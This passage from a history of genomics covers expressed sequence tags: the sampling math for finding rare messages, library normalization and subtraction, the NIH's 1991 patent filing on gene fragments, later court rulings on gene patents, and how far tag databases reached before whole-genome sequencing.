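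The $5 million to $6 million is also a minimum, because it assumes that every read finds a different gene. In the first batch, at most 337 of 609 reads did. If a failed read costs as much as a good one, each new gene costs $86 to $108. New genes were easiest to find in the first batch, because almost nothing was in the catalog yet.

### Why rare messages take so many reads

Suppose the messages from one gene make up a fraction *f* of the clones in a library. A randomly picked clone has a 1 − *f* chance of coming from another gene, so the chance that *N* clones all do is (1 − *f*)^*N*, or about e^(−*fN*) when *f* is small. For a 95 percent chance of seeing the gene at least once, e^(−*fN*) has to be 0.05, so *fN* has to be about 3. A message at one in 100,000 therefore takes about 300,000 reads. At Venter's prices, those reads would cost $14 million to $18 million and cover one library from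 one tissue.

How much this matters depends on how much the number of messages varies from gene to gene, and it varies widely. The typical cell that Soares and Efstratiadis describe contains about 500,000 messenger RNA molecules. Ten genes supply 5,000 copies each, another 1,000 supply 225 each, and another 15,000 supply an average of 15 each. With these figures, the formula gives the expected number of different genes in a library made from such a cell.

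| Clones read | From the 10 most active genes | From the 1,000 moderately active | From the 15,000 least active | Different genes in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 360 | 440 | 810 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 990 | 3,900 | 4,900 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 14,250 | 15,260 |

Four in five of the first thousand reads find a gene not seen before. After 10,000 reads, only about one in three does. This agrees with Bonaldo and colleagues, who expected repeats to exceed 60 percent once most of the common messages were in the catalog. After 100,000 reads, only one in 45 does, each new gene costs more than $2,000, and about 750 genes are still missing.

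The 15 copies are an average, so some messages are even harder to find. The rarest have a single copy per cell, or one in 500,000 messages, and a 95 percent chance of seeing a given one takes 1.5 million reads. *f* also measures only how common a message is in the tissue. Random picking will find a gene that a few cells use sparingly last, even though a broken copy may matter a great deal to a patient.

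### Normalization and subtraction

Besides sequencing more clones, biologists had two ways to improve their chances of finding new genes. One was to screen the library for common messages before sequencing. Wilcox and colleagues tested their clones against labeled cDNA from whole brain, which binds most strongly to clones of common messages. This let them avoid many of those clones, and of the 1,024 brain cDNAs they sequenced, more than 900 appeared to be new genes.

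The other was to change the library itself, through normalization. Biologists heat the cDNA until its two strands separate, then let them pair up again. Strands of common sequences meet their partners sooner, so they pair up while rare ones are still single. The biologists then pass the mixture through a column of hydroxyapatite, a mineral that binds double-stranded DNA, and put the single-stranded DNA that flows through back into bacteria.

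It works because pairing takes two strands, so its rate depends on the square of the concentration. If a sequence starts at concentration *c*, the amount still single-stranded after time *t* is *c*/(1 + *kct*), where *k* is a constant. When *kct* is large, this is close to 1/(*kt*), which doesn't depend on the starting concentration. If one cDNA starts out 10,000 times as common as another, and the reaction is stopped when about a tenth of the rare one's strands have paired, 99.9 percent of the common one's strands will have paired, leaving it only 11 times as common among the single strands.

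Marcelo Soares and colleagues achieved about this much with a library from infant brain. *Construction and characterization of a normalized cDNA library* (1994) reports that abundances ranged over four orders of magnitude in the original library and one in the normalized library. Normalization raised one unidentified cDNA from less than 0.0006 percent of the clones to 0.007 percent. By the sampling formula, a biologist would have needed at least 500,000 reads for a 95 percent chance of seeing it in the original library, and about 43,000 in the normalized one.

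The method worked less well on some RNAs. In the same library, one from the mitochondria (the parts of the cell that supply its energy) fell only from 1.4 to 1.0 percent of the clones. A rare member of a gene family can also pair with a strand from a common relative, and the column then removes both. Soares and Efstratiadis dealt with this by letting only the untranslated end of each message pair, because that end usually differs even between close relatives.

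Normalization evens out one library, but many genes are active in nearly every tissue, so a biologist who has sequenced a brain library will find the same genes again in a liver library. Subtraction removes these repeats. The biologist mixes the new library with a large excess of material from clones already sequenced, lets the matching strands pair up, and discards the pairs. Bonaldo and colleagues used about 5,000 sequenced clones this way to make a subtracted library from fetal liver and spleen.

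Both methods destroy information about how active each gene was, as *Quantitative comparison of EST libraries requires compensation for systematic biases* points out. Random picking from an ordinary library keeps that information, so Adams, Kerlavage and colleagues (1993), in *3,400 new expressed sequence tags identify diversity of transcripts in human brain*, found from their tags that the most abundant proteins in the brain were those of the cell's internal skeleton. By then Venter's group had tagged about 6,000 different brain genes.

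### What tags left out

Neither method can find a gene that the sampled tissue was not expressing. Its *f* is zero, so the chance of missing it is 1 no matter how many clones are read, and normalization has nothing to enrich. For introns and most control sequences, *f* is close to zero in every library. A good tag can lead a biologist to the complete cDNA or to the right place on the chromosome, but learning what switches the gene on requires sequencing the chromosome there.

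In their 1991 paper, Adams, Venter and their colleagues described both sides of the dispute much as others had in 1988. They wrote that coding sequences hold most of the information, but that cDNAs would miss some messages and the control sequences in introns and between genes. The tags greatly strengthened the case for starting with cDNAs by showing that one laboratory could find hundreds of new genes at about $100 each or less, but they did not answer either objection. Adams and his colleagues promised to tag "most human genes" within a few years. They also proposed using the tags to pick out the coding regions in chromosomal sequence, which assumed that someone would produce that sequence.

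Venter told *Science* at the time that the tags did not "eliminate the need for the Human Genome Project", though he also made them sound like a rival to it by calling them "a bargain by comparison to the genome project". The genome center largely agreed with him about the science, but it did not fund his tags or similar proposals from other groups. Watson had no objection to work on coding regions, but he wanted complete maps of the genome first, with lists of partial genes added later. He never answered Venter's April letter, and when the two men met at a Senate meeting that July, they argued about the patent application that the NIH had filed on the tags in June.

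## The fight over patents on gene fragments, 1991 to 2013

The suggestion to patent the tags came from Max Hensley, a patent lawyer at the biotechnology company Genentech, not from Venter. Hensley wrote to Reid Adler, who ran the NIH's Office of Technology Transfer, and urged him to talk to Venter about it. According to *A New Social Contract*, Adler first met Venter when Venter stopped him in a hallway to ask for directions. *Science* was due to print the paper on the first 609 clones about a month later. The NIH would lose its patent rights abroad unless it filed before the paper came out, which left no time for a public debate.

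*Patenting Human Genes* (Berkowitz and Kevles, 1998) reports that the NIH filed on June 20, 1991, the day before publication. The 400-page application covered the 337 sequences that matched no known human gene. For each one, the NIH claimed the sequence itself, the whole gene it came from, the protein the gene encodes and any antibodies raised against that protein. Venter did not try to link the sequences to functions or diseases. At the Senate meeting in July, he mentioned that the NIH planned to file on 1,000 sequences a month. At that rate, it would have claimed 100,000 genes in a little over eight years. Watson called the plan "sheer lunacy" and said that monkeys could run the sequencing machines.

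In 1980 the US Supreme Court allowed a patent on a genetically altered bacterium, in *Diamond v. Chakrabarty*. By 1991 companies had also patented cDNA copies of complete human genes, mostly to protect drugs made from the proteins. Few people objected to these patents. Unlike the companies, though, the NIH did not know what most of its sequences did.

### What an inventor has to show

An invention must be new to be patented. Patent lawyers treated an isolated copy of a gene as new because it does not occur in nature in that form. Rebecca Eisenberg, a law professor at the University of Michigan, explained in a 1990 article that even a sequence identical to a natural one could qualify on this ground. A tag that matched nothing in the databases therefore looked new, even though Venter had taken it from a DNA library that anyone could buy.

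An invention also has to be nonobvious, so a person with ordinary skill in the field would not readily have come up with it. Tags are hard to judge by this test because the method was routine for anyone who owned the machines, but nobody could have known a tag's sequence before reading it. Adler responded to the remark about monkeys by saying that the amount of work behind a discovery does not necessarily determine whether it deserves a patent.

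Utility, the requirement that an invention be useful, had rarely been a problem for applicants. The main precedent was the 1966 Supreme Court case *Brenner v. Manson*, in which Brenner was the Commissioner of Patents, not the biologist. Manson had found a new way to make a known steroid for which nobody had a use. The Court refused the patent because the public would get no benefit "in currently available form", and added that "a patent is not a hunting license". Eisenberg and Merges (1995), in *Opinion Letter as to the Patentability of Certain Inventions*, read the decision as a rule about timing that keeps basic discoveries public until someone has drawn a tangible benefit from them. They also thought the rule had become hard to apply, because by the 1990s companies were selling research tools to researchers, and a discovery could be on the market long before it benefited the general public.

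In the application, Venter proposed using the tags as probes to detect particular messenger RNAs in particular types of cell, and as markers for mapping genes to chromosomes. People hunting disease genes wanted the tags for these purposes. But a tag only labeled a gene, so a researcher could use one to find a gene and still have no idea what to do with that gene.

Finally, the application has to describe the invention well enough for a skilled person to make and use it without undue experimentation, a requirement called enablement. Anyone could remake a tag from its printed sequence, but a claim to the whole gene was harder to support. Adler argued that whoever disclosed a tag should be entitled to the gene if a researcher could get from the tag to the full coding sequence by conventional steps, even a dozen or more.

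The easier it is to get from a tag to its gene, the stronger the case that the tag's discoverer has enabled the gene, but the weaker the case that isolating the gene later is inventive. Eisenberg feared that the NIH's application might disclose too little to win broad claims but enough to make the complete genes obvious, in which case nobody could patent them.

### Why the NIH filed

Adler worried about much the same outcome, but he thought that publication would cause it whether or not the NIH filed. If the NIH published a tag without applying for a patent, a company might later use the tag to isolate the whole gene and find that its protein made a good drug. The patent office could then refuse the company a patent, because anyone could have obtained the gene from the published tag. Without a patent, the company might not pay to develop the drug. If the NIH filed, it could license its own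 rights to the company, and it could withdraw the application at any time, but it could not undo publication.

This was a good argument for filing in June 1991. Adler, Eisenberg and the patent lawyer Thomas Kiley all agreed that filing had been reasonable in three articles on the dispute in *Science* in August 1992. But the argument gave the NIH no reason to want the patents for their own sake, and it depended on a doubtful point of law that Congress could have settled. Venter later suggested a law under which disclosing part of a gene would not bar a patent on the whole gene, which would have made the NIH's application unnecessary. Bernadine Healy, the director of the NIH, supported him.

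Adler also had political reasons. During the 1980s Congress had passed several laws to push federally funded research into commercial use, and he expected lawmakers to blame the NIH if, for example, a Japanese company got the rights to human genes instead. If the NIH held the patents, it could favor companies that manufactured in the United States. He once asked genome researchers what better message they could send Congress when they wanted money than evidence of their commitment to commercial applications.

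Healy heard about the application only in the fall of 1991, when reporters called about Watson's remarks. She defended it as a way to keep the NIH's options open, and said it was "not a statement that we believe that patenting this material is the proper thing". Researchers would pay nothing for licenses. She later testified that the NIH was willing not to enforce patents on partial sequences of unknown function, except where a company needed a license to bring a treatment to market.

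Once the NIH had filed its patent applications, Venter released the sequences to GenBank and sent the DNA to a public repository, so some of the NIH's critics were wrong to think it was keeping the sequences secret. The dispute was over who could sell products based on the genes.

### Who objected, and why

Watson feared that whoever first read a piece of a gene would control everything others later learned about it, and that biomedical research would get tied up in lawsuits. When a congressman asked for his opinion at a budget hearing in March 1992, Watson said it would be better not to patent sequences "that you don't understand", but that he favored patents once someone knew what a sequence did. Adler's *Science* article suggested that "perhaps" the NIH should pursue patents only on complete coding sequences whose general function seemed apparent. *A New Social Contract* points out that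 the "perhaps" was the only difference between the two positions. Both men thought the decision to patent should depend on knowing the function, but they disagreed about whether to file while it was still unknown.

Geneticists mostly sided with Watson. The American Society of Human Genetics and the Human Genome Organization, an international body of genome scientists, each drafted a statement against the filing. The committees that advised the NIH and the Department of Energy on the genome project were "unanimous in deploring the decision". Maynard Olson, a geneticist who advised the project, compared the filing to "trying to patent the periodic table" and said patent law was not designed as a lottery for guessing combinations of letters.

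Adler had expected companies to welcome the policy, since he was trying to protect their future products. Their trade associations were divided:

- The Association of Biotechnology Companies, which had many small firms as members, supported the filing and encouraged the NIH to make more like it. It wanted exclusive licenses only for genes with a full sequence and a known function.
- The Industrial Biotechnology Association, whose members were larger, first praised the NIH for preserving its options. In June 1992 one of its committees recommended opposing the patents. The committee thought it unfair for the government to control a product "to whose development the Government contributed little".
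- The Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Association opposed patents on sequences of unknown use. *A New Social Contract* adds that it wanted the NIH to keep the existing application alive until governments could agree on sharing data. Berkowitz and Kevles describe it as simply hostile, and quote its warning that government licensing of gene sequences would "inevitably impede" research on new medicines.

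The larger companies also objected that several owners could hold patents on different pieces of one gene, so a company developing a drug would have to keep comparing its sequences with thousands of others to find out whom it owed. If the patents were granted only in the United States, American firms would pay fees that their foreign competitors would not. By August 1992 Adler had conceded that the trade associations had no interest in exclusive licenses to sequences of unknown function.

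Eisenberg argued that the NIH's patents would encourage investment only if they were broad enough to give a company an effective monopoly on a product, and only if companies could not get such a monopoly later by themselves. She called both premises "questionable but neither clearly wrong". Kiley was much harsher. He saw the application as an extreme case of a habit throughout biotechnology, in which applicants tried to control "the means of making discoveries" by patenting the earliest steps toward them. He wrote that such applications listed uses to support the patents until somebody found out "what the DNA is really good for". He still wanted the NIH to press on, so that the Supreme Court could decide whether such small contributions deserved such large monopolies.

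Britain's Medical Research Council had already considered patenting its own cDNA fragments, but decided against it on advice that the patents would not be granted. In March 1992 the science minister, Alan Howarth, announced that the council would apply after all, because researchers in Britain could otherwise be at a disadvantage. That July the council applied for patents on about 1,200 fragments, some of which overlapped with Venter's, while saying that it opposed such patents. Its technology director later said that filing had got it a seat "at any table where the issue was discussed". The French research minister, Hubert Curien, refused to do the same and warned that commercializing basic sequence data could be the "death warrant" of the genome project.

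Britain's decision to file was reasonable given the American one, because even a government that expected the patents to fail could not be sure of it, and filing cost little. But if every country reasoned this way, each would withhold its data until it had filed, and several groups would pay to sequence the same genes. The NIH's application could cause this harm even if no patent was ever granted.

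### Watson's resignation and Venter's departure

Watson and Healy had been on bad terms since 1985, when Healy was in charge of biology in the White House science office. While complaining to reporters about the administration's policies, Watson had said that the person in that job was "either a woman or unimportant". After Healy took over the NIH in 1991, they rarely spoke. Watson agreed that fall to stop criticizing the patent application in public, but he kept attacking it among friends, and Healy heard about it. In October she chose Venter to lead the planning of genome research in the NIH's own laboratories, which Watson's circle took as a sign that she preferred Venter's advice to Watson's.

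The quarrel that ended Watson's tenure had little to do with patents. Frederick Bourke, a businessman, wanted to start a sequencing company in Seattle and was trying to recruit John Sulston and Robert Waterston, who led the project to sequence the worm *C. elegans* in Britain and the United States. Watson worked to stop him. On February 25, 1992, Bourke complained to Healy by letter, and others called her office to allege that Watson's shares in companies gave him a conflict of interest. Healy had his holdings reviewed. The ethics official on the case said he had found nothing improper and meant to recommend a waiver, but Healy did not want to sign one.

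On March 26, 1992, the day after the budget hearing at which he had criticized patents on sequences nobody understood, Watson told friends that he had to go. He resigned on April 10, by fax from Cold Spring Harbor. Berkowitz and Kevles write that Watson gave the patents as his reason. Cook-Deegan thought that Watson and NIH director Bernadine Healy could have found a compromise on patents, and blamed their break on poor communication and personal style. He also thought the dispute shortened Watson's time in government by only about a year.

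Venter resigned from the NIH on July 13, on good terms, to run a new nonprofit laboratory, the Institute for Genomic Research. A venture capital firm promised it $70 million over ten years, and a sister company, Human Genome Sciences, got the commercial rights to the institute's discoveries. By this time hardly anyone involved with the tags wanted the NIH to get its patent. In May Venter had signed a resolution in Brazil against patents on naturally occurring gene sequences. He said he hoped the NIH's patent would not be granted, although by law he would have received at least 15 percent of any royalties. The new institute's backer, Wallace Steinberg, hoped the patent office would reject at least the claims on sequences of unknown function, because they threatened later patents on drugs.

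### The rejection and the withdrawal

The NIH had revised its application on February 12, 1992. It added 2,375 sequences and dropped the claims to proteins and antibodies, but kept the claims to the tags and their genes. It also moved the method for making tags into a separate registration that dedicated it to the public, so that nobody else could patent it.

On August 20 the patent office rejected all 24 claims, calling them "vague, indefinite, misdescriptive, incomplete, inaccurate, and incomprehensible" in a thirty-page document. The examiners found that the tags failed every test, but their reasoning mostly concerned novelty and obviousness, whereas public critics had talked mainly about utility. The examiners ruled that the tags were not new because the DNA came from a commercial library. Healy objected that by this logic nobody could patent a substance isolated from blood or saliva.

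The examiners also argued, more strangely, that the tags were obvious. Geneticists had an old rule of thumb that 15 letters of DNA were enough to identify a gene. The examiners took random 15-letter runs from the application, found some of them in published sequences, and concluded that a skilled person could have used the published pieces as probes to find Venter's tags.

The rule of thumb was wrong. There are 4^15, or about 1.07 billion, possible sequences of 15 letters, so any given one would occur about three times in a random genome the size of the human one. A tag of 397 letters contains 383 overlapping runs of 15, and one of them should turn up by chance about once in every 2.8 million letters of unrelated DNA. The databases already held far more than 2.8 million letters, so the examiners could have found such matches for almost any gene, including those on which their office had already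 granted patents.

Patent applications that later succeeded were often rejected at first, and Adler had predicted this rejection. *Science* faxed the document to patent lawyers, none of whom thought the objections were insurmountable. But Michael Astrue, the chief counsel of the NIH's parent department, had forbidden the NIH to answer the objections. He had already asked the patent office to stop examining the application, arguing that most of it did not describe "the function or use of the sequence". Officials cut the rejection from Healy's written statement for a Senate hearing on September 22, but she revealed it at the hearing anyway. Three days later the NIH applied to patent another 4,448 sequences.

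Astrue left the government, and the department approved an appeal at the end of 1992. The patent office issued a final rejection of the earlier claims in August 1993 and a first rejection of the newer ones that December, according to Eisenberg and Merges. By then Harold Varmus had replaced Healy. In February 1994, partly on Eisenberg's advice, Varmus withdrew all the applications, which covered 6,869 tags, and said that such patents were "not in the best interests of the public or science". The Medical Research Council withdrew its applications soon afterward.

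Varmus's decision spared the NIH from using public money to pursue something that its director hoped to lose, as David Galas, formerly of the Department of Energy, put it. It also left the law as it had been in 1991. Paul Berg had warned that withdrawing the patent "would resolve nothing". The decision did not affect the applications that companies had filed, including those from Human Genome Sciences on 9,900 tags and Incyte Pharmaceuticals on more than 40,000.

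### How the law came to require a function

For a few years the patent office seemed to be moving toward the companies' position. In 1995 it told its examiners not to reject an application for lack of utility if a skilled person would find the stated use credible. A tag could easily pass that test because everyone believed it worked as a probe. By the time Berkowitz and Kevles wrote, an official had surprised a scientific meeting in Seattle by announcing that tags were patentable.

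The office then changed course. In training materials from 1999, it used the example of a cDNA fragment to teach examiners that finding the full gene was not enough as the only stated use. Guidelines published on January 5, 2001, made the standard official. A use now had to be specific to the invention rather than common to a whole class of similar ones. It also had to be substantial, meaning a "real world" use other than further research to find out what the invention was good for.

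The test case concerned maize. Dane Fisher and Raghunath Lalgudi had applied for a patent, on behalf of the agricultural company Monsanto, on five tags of 331 to 429 letters from the leaves of flowering plants. They did not know the function of any of the genes. They listed seven uses:

1. mapping the maize genome
2. measuring how much of a message a tissue contains
3. supplying primers for PCR
4. detecting differences in DNA between plants
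5. finding the promoters (the control sequences beside the genes)
6. controlling the production of proteins
7. finding related genes in other species

The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, ruled against the applicants by two votes to one in *In re Dane K. Fisher and Raghunath V. Lalgudi* (2005).

Chief Judge Paul Michel wrote for the majority that the uses were not specific, since they applied equally to the more than 32,000 tags disclosed in the same application and to any tag from any organism. The uses were also not substantial, because Fisher and Lalgudi had no evidence that anyone had used the five tags to find even one promoter or one difference between plants, and a promoter found this way would itself have needed a use. The tags were tools for further research, and a patent on them would have been the "hunting license" that the Supreme Court refused to grant in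 1966.

The inventors could have listed all seven uses before sequencing anything, because a tag that comes from one gene can be used to find that gene, mark its place on a chromosome and detect its messenger RNA, whatever the gene does. To name a use that one tag had and the other 32,000 did not, they would have had to learn something about its gene that sequencing alone could not show, such as what its protein did or what happened to a plant without it. Venter also lacked this knowledge for most of the tags in his catalog.

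The patent office's appeal board had described a range from no knowledge of a gene to complete knowledge, with the legal threshold somewhere in between, and placed the maize tags at the bottom. One of Venter's tags that resembled the fruit fly gene *Notch* would have ranked slightly higher, because a biologist could guess that the human gene helped to direct development. The Federal Circuit did not say how good such a guess had to be to meet the threshold.

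Judge Randall Rader dissented. He wrote that scientists advance in small steps, and that a tool that takes them one step closer to understanding a gene is useful even if many steps remain. He compared the tags to a microscope, which lets a doctor recognize a tumor without knowing why it grows. The majority answered that a microscope immediately shows the structure of whatever is under it, while a tag detects only DNA that matches it.

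Rader was surely right that tags helped research, and the majority's demand for a benefit to the public in "currently available form" would, if applied strictly, rule out many laboratory tools. But his comparison of tags to microscopes overlooks the fact that a biologist who cannot get a license for one microscope can buy another, while each gene has only one sequence. The government and its supporters, who included Genentech, Eli Lilly and the National Academy of Sciences, had warned of overlapping patents on the same gene. The majority declined to weigh this kind of harm, saying that such concerns were for Congress.

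Rader thought the patent office had picked the wrong test, because it wanted to turn away small contributions and obviousness is the test for that. He blamed his own court for depriving the office of that test in *In re Deuel* (1995), which held that a general method for cloning a gene did not make the gene's particular sequence obvious. Under that ruling, Adler's fear of 1991 was probably exaggerated, since a published tag is mainly a means of finding a gene whose full sequence is still unknown. In 2009 the court largely abandoned *Deuel* in *In re Kubin*, with Rader writing the opinion. Tags can fail the obviousness test because they were easy to find, or the utility test because too little is known about them.

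### Natural DNA and cDNA

The last major question was whether anyone could patent a gene whose function was known. Myriad Genetics, a company in Salt Lake City, held patents on *BRCA1* and *BRCA2*, two genes in which harmful mutations greatly raise the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. Because this link was known, a test for the mutations had an obvious medical use. The Association for Molecular Pathology, a professional society for people who run genetic tests, sued to overturn the patents.

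In June 2013 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that a naturally occurring stretch of DNA is a product of nature, and that nobody can patent it merely by isolating it. This overturned the rule that Eisenberg had described in 1990 and that the patent office had relied on for decades. But the Court allowed patents on cDNA, because it is made in a laboratory and lacks the natural gene's introns. Myriad's opponents had objected that nature determines the order of the exons, since the cell splices them together. The Court agreed, but held that a technician who makes cDNA still creates something new.

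A cDNA is therefore eligible for a patent because it lacks the introns found in the natural gene. The Court noted an exception for very short pieces, which may not span a point where an intron was removed and may then be identical to natural DNA. A tag is short enough to come from a single exon, so some of the tags that the NIH claimed in 1991 would fail under *Myriad* as well as under *Fisher*. A longer cDNA would be eligible under *Myriad*, but its owner would still have to say what it was for.

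In a 2026 question to Sue Peschin of the Alliance for Aging Research, Senator Charles Grassley said the ruling had helped bring the price of genetic testing down from thousands of dollars to hundreds. Peschin was a witness at a hearing on the Patent Eligibility Restoration Act of 2025, a bill that could change the rule. It would replace the exceptions that judges have made to patent eligibility, including the one in *Myriad*, with a list in the statute. A 2022 version would have made isolated human genes eligible, according to Patently-O's *PERA 2025* (2025).

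The witnesses disagreed about whether the current version would do so too. Peschin (2026), in *Questions for the Record*, answered that naturally occurring human genes would stay ineligible for patents. Debra Leonard, a past president of the association that sued Myriad, thought this protection was ineffective. Leonard (2026), in *Questions for the Record*, pointed out that the bill excludes only an "unmodified" human gene, and that under its wording a gene no longer counts as unmodified once someone has purified it. If courts read the clause that way, isolating a gene would again be enough to make it eligible for a patent, as it was before 2013.

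The bill has not changed the law yet. The Senate Judiciary Committee held its first full hearing on it on July 14, 2026, and Crane (2026), in *PERA*, still described it as a proposal on November 19. Courts still apply *Myriad*. In February 2026, the Federal Circuit upheld the patent eligibility of genetically engineered cells used in gene therapy. Patently-O's *Parts vs. Whole* (2026) traces that decision in part to the Supreme Court's ruling on cDNA.

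Even if Congress passed the bill, it would probably not revive patents on tags of unknown function. A&O Shearman's *The Patent Eligibility Restoration Act* (2026) explains that the bill does not change the rules on novelty, obviousness and disclosure. Fisher and Lalgudi lost on disclosure as well as utility, because they could not tell others how to use a piece of DNA without knowing what its gene did.

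## What gene-fragment databases found and missed, and why the whole genome was sequenced, 1992 to 2004

The patent dispute did little to slow tag collection, because a company could sell early access to a database even if it never owned the genes in it. Under the agreement that set up Venter's Institute for Genomic Research, its sister company, Human Genome Sciences, saw each new tag six months before publication. The company could extend this lead to a year for sequences that looked like drug targets. It soon sold its early access to the drug company SmithKline Beecham for $125 million, according to *The Common Thread* (Sulston, 2002), a memoir by the leader of the British half of the worm project. Academic scientists could search the database freely after the delay, but the company kept a claim on any product that came out of their work.

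Incyte, in California, had been trying without much success to isolate proteins that might make good drugs. Then Randy Scott, one of its founders, read about Venter's tags in the *New York Times* and switched the company to cataloging genes. Drug companies were soon eager to pay for access to the catalog.

By December 1994 the public databases held only 38,594 tags, while Venter's institute had passed 100,000 that spring. Merck, a competitor of SmithKline Beecham, then paid for a large public collection at Washington University in St. Louis. The DNA came from the IMAGE Consortium, which, according to Kreeger's *Sequence Of Events*, had begun as an informal arrangement among colleagues to share cDNA libraries for free. The sequences went without delay into dbEST, a public database for tags that GenBank had opened in 1992. In *Generation and Analysis of 280,000 Human Expressed Sequence Tags*,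 Hillier, Lennon and colleagues (1996) reported 319,311 tags from 194,031 clones and 17 tissues. They read most clones from both ends, and sampled a library heavily only while more than 40 percent of its sequences were still new.

In September 1995 *Nature* devoted a supplement to the largest survey so far, *Initial assessment of human gene diversity and expression patterns*. The survey combined 174,472 new tags from 300 libraries with 118,406 from dbEST, for a total of 83 million letters. Joining the overlapping tags by computer left 87,983 distinct sequences, of which only 10,214 belonged to known genes.

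The survey also compared the 30 tissues that had each supplied more than 1,000 tags, and only eight genes appeared in all 30. The number was this low mostly because the tissues had been sampled so thinly. By the sampling formula, a gene that supplied one in every 1,000 messages in every tissue would have a 63 percent chance of appearing among 1,000 tags from one tissue, but only about one chance in a million of appearing in all 30. Using far more tags, *How many human genes can be defined as housekeeping* later estimated that about 40 percent of human genes are active in every tissue.

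### Two disease genes

The tags were most useful to researchers who already suspected a particular kind of gene. Hereditary nonpolyposis colorectal cancer is an inherited form of colon cancer. By early 1994 geneticists had traced some cases to a human relative of *mutS*, a bacterial gene that helps correct mistakes in newly copied DNA. Bacteria also need the gene *mutL* to make these corrections, so a human relative of *mutL* was worth looking for.

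Venter's institute searched its tags for one and found three candidates within minutes, BioWorld reported. Mapping placed one of them, *MLH1*, on chromosome 3, within one centimorgan (very roughly a million letters) of markers that relatives with the cancer tended to inherit together. Groups at Creighton University in Omaha and the University of Helsinki then analyzed blood from ten extended families. *Mutation of a mutL homolog in hereditary colon cancer* (1994) reported mutations that would disrupt the MLH1 protein in such families.

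The search took minutes only because other people had spent years studying bacterial DNA repair and tracing the disease through families. The paper came out in *Science* on March 18, 1994. *Mutation in the DNA mismatch repair gene homologue hMLH1* (1994), from a rival group, described the same gene in *Nature* on the same day.

The second case began in June 1995, when a team at the University of Toronto published a gene on chromosome 14, then called *S182*, that carries mutations in some families with early-onset Alzheimer's disease. Rudolph Tanzi of Massachusetts General Hospital, a co-author, ran its sequence through a database of tags. Gerard Schellenberg, who had been hunting for the same gene, told BioWorld that this was what people did with a new gene to get an idea of its function. One tag came from a gene that closely resembled *S182* and turned out to lie on chromosome 1, where geneticists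 had already mapped another inherited form of the disease. Within two months, Levy-Lahad, Wasco and colleagues had proposed this gene, now called presenilin 2, as the cause of that form in *Candidate gene for the chromosome 1 familial Alzheimer's disease locus*.

Both searches were for relatives of a known gene, so neither would have found a tag that resembled no known gene, however important the gene it came from.

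### How many genes the tags had reached

In 1991 Venter told *Science* that cDNAs would yield 80 or 90 percent of human genes. Sulston told the same reporter, "Eight or nine percent is more like it", which he later said was a joke. Nobody could check either number without a complete genome to compare the cDNAs with.

The worm *C. elegans* was the first animal whose genome allowed such a check. *Genome Sequence of the Nematode C. elegans* (C. elegans Sequencing Consortium, 1998) described a sequence of 97 million letters with 19,099 predicted protein-coding genes. By then, a Japanese group led by Yuji Kohara had contributed 67,815 worm tags from an estimated 7,432 genes. About 40 percent of the predicted genes had a matching tag, but the tags confirmed only about 15 percent of the coding sequence because each tag covers only part of a gene.

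Some of the untagged genes might have been mistakes by the prediction program, in which case the tags had found more than 40 percent of the real genes. To test this, biologists later took 1,222 of the nearly 10,000 predicted genes that still had no tag, made primers for each one from the genome sequence, and tried to copy it out of a cDNA library. *Open-reading-frame sequence tags (OSTs) support the existence of at least 17,300 genes* reports that at least 70 percent of them were real. If the sample was typical, tags had missed about 7,000 real worm genes. Messages from these genes were in the library but were too rare to find by random picking, though biologists who already knew the sequence could copy them out.

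Tag collections were also more likely to miss the genes that biologists knew least about, those with no recognizable relative outside the nematodes. In the worm, 20 percent of these genes had a tag, compared with 60 percent of the rest. The consortium suggested that genes shared by many species tend to be more active, perhaps because many of them have routine functions that every cell needs.

Still, tags took far fewer reads per gene found than sequencing the whole genome did. Human Genome News' *International Team Delivers C. elegans Sequence* (1999) reported two million reads for the whole worm project, or about 105 for each predicted gene. Kohara's group had needed about nine reads per gene, though its tags had found the easy genes. The comparison would have favored tags more strongly in humans, because exons make up 27 percent of the worm's genome and only a percent or two of ours.

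More tags would eventually have picked up more of the rare genes. Other omissions came from the method itself:

- Reverse transcriptase often stops before it reaches the far end of the message, so many cDNAs lack the beginning of the gene.
- Some working RNAs have no run of A's for the enzyme to start from. The worm has 659 genes for transfer RNAs, which carry amino acids to the growing protein, and standard libraries largely leave them out.
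- Tags leave out nearly all of the introns and the DNA between genes, which together make up 73 percent of the worm's genome.

Human tissues that are hard to obtain remained a problem for years. By December 2009 the public database held about 8.3 million human tags, or about 400 per gene. *Meta-analytical biomarker search of EST expression data reveals three differentially expressed candidates* found that, of the tags that were suitable for comparing tissues and matched a known transcript, 26 percent came from the brain and no more than 6.4 percent came from any other tissue.

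### Counting one gene several times

Tag collections also led to the opposite mistake of counting one gene as two. *CLU*, a paper on sorting tags by computer, explains that a message may be several thousand letters long, while the average tag in the database had 360. Tags from opposite ends of one message therefore don't overlap, and a computer assigns them to different genes. The 1995 survey described the 77,769 sequences that matched no known gene as previously unknown genes. That is nearly four times the number of protein-coding genes that humans turned out to have.

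Hillier and colleagues tried to avoid this by comparing only tags from the end of the message that carries the run of A's, which ought to give one group per gene. They got 44,335 groups and warned that this could be a maximum, partly because one gene can produce messages that end in different places. Of the 27,919 end tags that matched a known human message, 77 percent matched its recorded end. Another 21.5 percent matched inside it, at a point where at least one other tag also matched, so most of these were probably real alternative endings.

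Errors like this also affected estimates of the total number of genes. Researchers usually calculated the share of known genes that had a tag, then divided the number of tag groups by that share. *The Gene Guessing Game* (Dunham, 2000) describes an early attempt in which tags matched 1,877 of 3,483 known coding regions, or 54 percent, and formed another 40,077 groups that matched none. Dividing the roughly 42,000 groups by 0.54 gives about 78,000 genes. After allowing for duplicates, the researchers estimated 60,000 to 70,000.

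Fragments inflated the number of groups, which pushed the estimate up. But known genes tend to be active ones, so 54 percent probably overstated the share of all genes with a tag, which pushed the estimate down. Nobody could tell from the tags alone which bias was larger. By 2000 two research teams had each cleaned up more than a million tags and applied versions of this method. One estimated 120,000 genes and the other 35,000.

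A chromosome sequence makes it much easier to recognize fragments of the same gene. If two tags lie a few thousand letters apart on the same strand, and a program can trace a plausible gene through both, they probably come from the same gene. The worm's genome therefore helped to reveal genes the tags had missed and to join pieces that had been counted separately.

### Why the full sequence won support

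Funders agreed to pay for sequencing the whole genome partly because of the tags' shortcomings and partly because sequencing had become cheaper. In 1993 Britain's Medical Research Council gave £10 million over five years toward finishing the worm's genome, on the understanding that the NIH would pay for the other half. If both halves cost the same, the remaining 94 million letters came to about 21 pence each, or roughly 30 cents. Gilbert had assumed a dollar per letter in 1986.

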